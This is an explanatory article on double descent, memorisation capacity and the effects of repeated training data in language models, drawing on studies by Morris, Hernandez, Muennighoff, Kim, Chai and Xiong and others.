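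Most large language models are trained on about one pass through their text, which limits overtraining. Training also stops long before they fit the text exactly. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, training uses computing power most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter, and many models are trained on far more. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By contrast, the Transformers that showed a peak in test error in 2019 experiments made many passes through small sets of translated sentences.

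Most recipes also use weight decay, with a standard strength of 0.1. Regularisation may help explain the missing peak, as Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest. But the amount of text probably matters more, because the same weight decay doesn't prevent overfitting when text is scarce.

Early stopping affected the first well-known curves. In the experiments for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the researchers ended each run when its test loss stopped improving, so they expected larger models always to do better. But Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that the loss in those experiments could rise when a model had too many parameters.

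### What counts as a sample

As with the translation Transformers, n depends on what counts as a sample. A billion tokens cut into sequences of 4,096 give about 240,000 sequences or a billion next-token targets. Multiplying those targets by 50,000 possible tokens, as the nK rule does, gives 50 trillion. The largest count is about 200 million times the smallest.

An and Huang (2026), in *Exact theory of next-token prediction*, found the right count for a model simple enough to solve. It has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the part of a Transformer that compares tokens with one another. Each token is a list of p random numbers, and the model has p trained weights, one for each position in the list. The model reads c tokens and outputs a mixture of them. Each token's share of the mixture depends on how well it matches the last token after rescaling by the weights.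 A teacher model of the same form generates the targets.

The output is a list of p numbers, but as a mixture of c known tokens it contains only c independent pieces of information about the weights. So n sequences supply n × c equations in p unknowns, and with noisy targets the test error peaks at

n × c = p

With 500 weights and sequences of ten tokens, test error peaks at 50 sequences. Otherwise the model behaves like linear regression. A weight penalty makes the peak finite. Without noise, the error of a model with p weights trained on n sequences of c tokens falls as 1 − nc/p until it reaches zero, which is Krogh and Hertz's result with nc in place of n. Simulations with 500 weights agreed with the theory.

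This model trains only on the last token of each sequence, so a longer context raises the token count without adding targets. Its tokens are also independent of one another, whereas real text is partly predictable, and a predictable token gives a model less to memorise. Measuring the data in bits is one way to allow for this.

### Capacity in bits

Morris and colleagues measured how many bits a language model can store by training it on random text, which has no patterns to learn. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token contained 11 bits and each sequence 704. After training, they calculated how many bits an ideal code based on the model's predictions would need for the same sequences, and counted the reduction as the amount the model had memorised.

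The models memorised small data sets completely. As the data grew, the total amount memorised levelled off at a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a random token takes about three parameters to store. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits added no capacity.

This figure is only a lower limit on capacity, because gradient descent may miss better solutions. It also varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to random labels and a different family of Transformers, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Capacity was again nearly proportional to model size, so that relationship is better established than the number of bits per parameter.

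Morris and colleagues then found that test loss rose as they enlarged the training set, until the data contained about as many bits as the model could store, and then fell quickly. This pattern, called sample-wise double descent, occurred with both random tokens and real web text.

With random tokens, the loss falls beyond the peak only because the model stops making confident mistakes, but real text has patterns to learn, so the model's predictions actually improve during the second descent. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory, that a model without room to store every sequence separately has to rely on what the sequences share.

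The peak on real text occurred at roughly 100,000 sequences, depending on model size. Each run took a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so a model passed through a data set of that size about 20,000 times, far more than ordinary language models do in training.

By this estimate, ordinary models are also far from their threshold. A loss of 2.0 nats per token, typical for a model with 800 million parameters, equals about 2.9 bits per token. At that rate, 20 tokens per parameter contain 16 times as many bits as a model can store at 3.6 bits per parameter. For the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the data contain about 1,500 times as many bits as the model can store.

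### Stored examples and general features

A much smaller model shows what a network stores on each side of the peak. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a network to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into just two and then reconstruct the list. Each number, or feature, was zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical input had about ten active features. The output for an input x was

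ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where the matrix W does the compression and its transpose Wᵀ the reconstruction.

Two hidden numbers can be drawn as a point on a plane, which makes the solutions visible:

- **With few training examples,** each example had its own direction on the plane, and together they formed the corners of a regular polygon. The network had memorised the examples, and its treatment of individual features looked random.
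- **With many examples,** five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest. It reconstructed those five features in any input, whether new or old.
- **In between,** neither pattern was clear, and the average test loss over four training sets had a distinct bump.

The targets contained no noise, since each was identical to its input. Henighan and colleagues attribute the double descent to the unavoidable error in compressing 10,000 independent features into two numbers. When they varied both the number of hidden units and the number of examples, they found regions where more data hurt performance and regions where a larger model did. The results were sensitive to weight decay and training time, as in earlier work on double descent.

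Parameter counts are a poor predictor of where this bump occurs. The network has 30,000 parameters, 20,000 in W and 10,000 in b. The p = n rule puts the threshold at 30,000 examples, while the nK rule puts it at three, because each example has 10,000 outputs. The messy range ran from about 700 to about 5,000 examples. The nK rule fails because nearly all the targets are zero. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so most targets impose an inequality on that input instead of an exact equation.

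Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes, but his results were messy between about 100 and 20,000 examples, with far higher test loss in that range. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He also tested what determines when the network switches to general features. Changing the weight decay did not affect when the switch happened, but changing how often features occurred did. In networks with two hidden units, the switch happened when each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set. This suggests that the end of the peak depends partly on how often the data repeat a pattern, not only on how much the network can store. The result was less clear with more hidden units.

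In another experiment, Jermyn put five copies of one example into a training set of 30,000. The network stored that example in place of one of its five general features.

### Repeating a small part of the data

Large collections of web text contain many accidental duplicates, and developers sometimes repeat high-quality text on purpose. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested how much harm this repetition does (*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, 2022). They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 90% of these were unique, and the other 10% came from a smaller set that was repeated. This set could be 1% of the total, repeated ten times, or 0.01%, repeated a thousand times.

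A model with 800 million parameters did worst when about 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, which raised its test loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters. Fewer or many more repeats did much less damage.

Model size had a similar effect. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, but a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. Performance began to suffer where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, so these models were near the threshold for the repeated text but far from it for the full dataset.

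When Hernandez and colleagues raised the share of repeated data in the training set to 90%, the test loss of some models fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. This is the clearest case of epoch-wise double descent in a language model, and it required between 100 and 10,000 repeats. With a 50% share, the temporary rise in loss became a long plateau.

They explain the damage by a rough calculation. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0, and one half that size about 2.2. If the larger model gives up half of its capacity to memorise the repeated 10% perfectly, its average training loss is

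0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly below 2.0. Training therefore favours memorisation even at a high cost to everything else. A tiny set takes little capacity to memorise, and a large one that repeats only a few times is too hard to memorise, so the worst case lies between them.

Repeated data hurt copying more than overall performance. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data, the overall loss rose as if the model had been shrunk by a factor of at most 1.15. On a test of copying, in which the same paragraph appears 11 times in a row, the effect was like shrinking the model by a factor of up to three. Hernandez and colleagues also found damage to induction heads, the parts of a Transformer that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier. Copying works the same way for any text, so this is some evidence that memorising specific passages displaces general skills,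 as the duplicated example did in Jermyn's tiny network.

These experiments gave every model 100 billion tokens regardless of its size, which is a weakness. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated them with training data in proportion to model size, and repeated data again made up 10% of the total. Test loss still peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, typically about 3% above the loss without repetition. The table compares their smallest and largest models at 20 tokens per parameter. The last row is an estimate that assumes 5 bits per token and a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter.

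| | 34 million parameters | 344 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmful number of repeats | About 1,400 | About 155 |
| Size of the repeated set at that point | 50,000 tokens | 4.5 million tokens |
| Computing power wasted | 19% | 33% |
| Share of capacity needed to store the set | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The percentages of wasted computing power are approximate because they come from a scaling law with only six data points. The loss peaked in every series, but in some it hardly fell again at the highest repeat counts.

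The last row casts doubt on the idea that the repeated text fills up the model. The most harmful set takes up very little of the estimated capacity, and its size grows almost with the square of model size, while capacity grows only linearly. However, a model memorising text during a limited training run may use its capacity much less efficiently than the measurements of Morris and colleagues suggest.

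Chudnovsky and colleagues offer a statistical explanation that doesn't depend on language. They fitted a linear regression that used only some of the inputs, so the omitted ones acted as noise. This noise partly averages out across independent samples, but copies of one sample all have the same noise. In the fitted weights, r copies add r² times the noise variance of one sample, while r independent samples would add only r times as much. A few copies have little influence. If a small set repeats very often, the model fits it exactly and uses its remaining degrees of freedom to fit the other samples. The copies distort the fit most between these extremes, and the test error peaked there in simulations.

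### Repeating all of the data

Developers must train on the whole data set more than once when a language has little written text or when they have used up all the available text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure the effect of this repetition. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass through 178 billion. Further passes helped less and less, and the loss rose when there were too many passes or parameters.

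Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go if computing power is unlimited but the text is not. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though they chose the best number of epochs and learning rate for each size. They then tuned the weight decay as well:

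| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily with model size, approximately as 3.43 + 0.05/p^1.02, where p is the number of parameters in billions. Kim and colleagues note that this agrees with the theorems on optimal regularisation in regression. The best weight decay was four times as high for the largest model as for the smallest, which agrees with the warning from work on convolutional networks that no single value suits every size.

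The rise under standard settings is not an ordinary double descent peak. The best standard model had a loss of 3.75, or about 5.4 bits per token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 300 million parameters could store 200 million such tokens, so by this estimate the threshold lies near 300 million. The loss was still falling there and rose only between 600 million and 1.4 billion. Choosing the best number of epochs is a form of early stopping, which would hide a peak at the threshold. The experiment doesn't show whether the loss would fall again in larger models with the same weak penalty.

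Averaging models lowered the loss more than enlarging them. Three models with 300 million parameters each, averaged together, had a lower loss than Kim and colleagues predict for a single model of unlimited size. The best models for averaging were trained with less weight decay and for more epochs than the best single model, so each one overfitted more. This is consistent with the earlier results from averaging image networks.

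### Overfitting or a second descent

Several studies in 2026 measured the harm from repetition more precisely. Lovelace and colleagues added one term to the Chinchilla law,

P × (epochs − 1) × p/u

where u is the number of unique tokens and P is a constant that they fitted to the data. Increasing the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered P by about 70%. The term depends on a parameter-to-sample ratio, with unique tokens as the samples, but it never falls as that ratio rises. Their more flexible versions of the term behave the same way, so the law describes overfitting without a second descent.

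Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, arrived at almost the same quantity. They found that repeating tokens, instead of training on the same number of fresh ones, raised the loss by an amount roughly proportional to (epochs − 1) × p/u. With a billion unique tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number of epochs hardly changed if the unique text grew in proportion to the model. Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next gave a much higher loss than repeating the whole set, even with the same number of parameters, tokens and epochs.

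Neither study reports a second descent, but neither trained for long enough to rule one out:

| Experiment | Passes through the repeated text | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues, 90% repeated | 100 to 10,000 | Falls, rises and falls again |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 100 million tokens | Up to 1,500 | Rises at about 200 epochs, then falls again |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Up to 16 | Falls, then rises |
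| Chai and Xiong, main experiment | Up to 16 | Falls, then rises |

Muennighoff and colleagues described their result as double descent, but they excluded most of the runs behind it when fitting their scaling law, because the formula assumes that more epochs never raise the loss. Language models can therefore show a second descent, but it has appeared only after hundreds of epochs, and the loss may not fall below its first minimum.

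Two other follow-ups look only for that minimum. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tunes the number of epochs and the regularisation to find the lowest loss for each model size. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trains models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 3 billion unique tokens, and finds that batch size also affects the lowest loss reached. Applying weight decay to the table of token representations and cutting the text into different sequences in each epoch both lower it further. Since training ends near the minimum, such experiments would not show whether a second descent follows.
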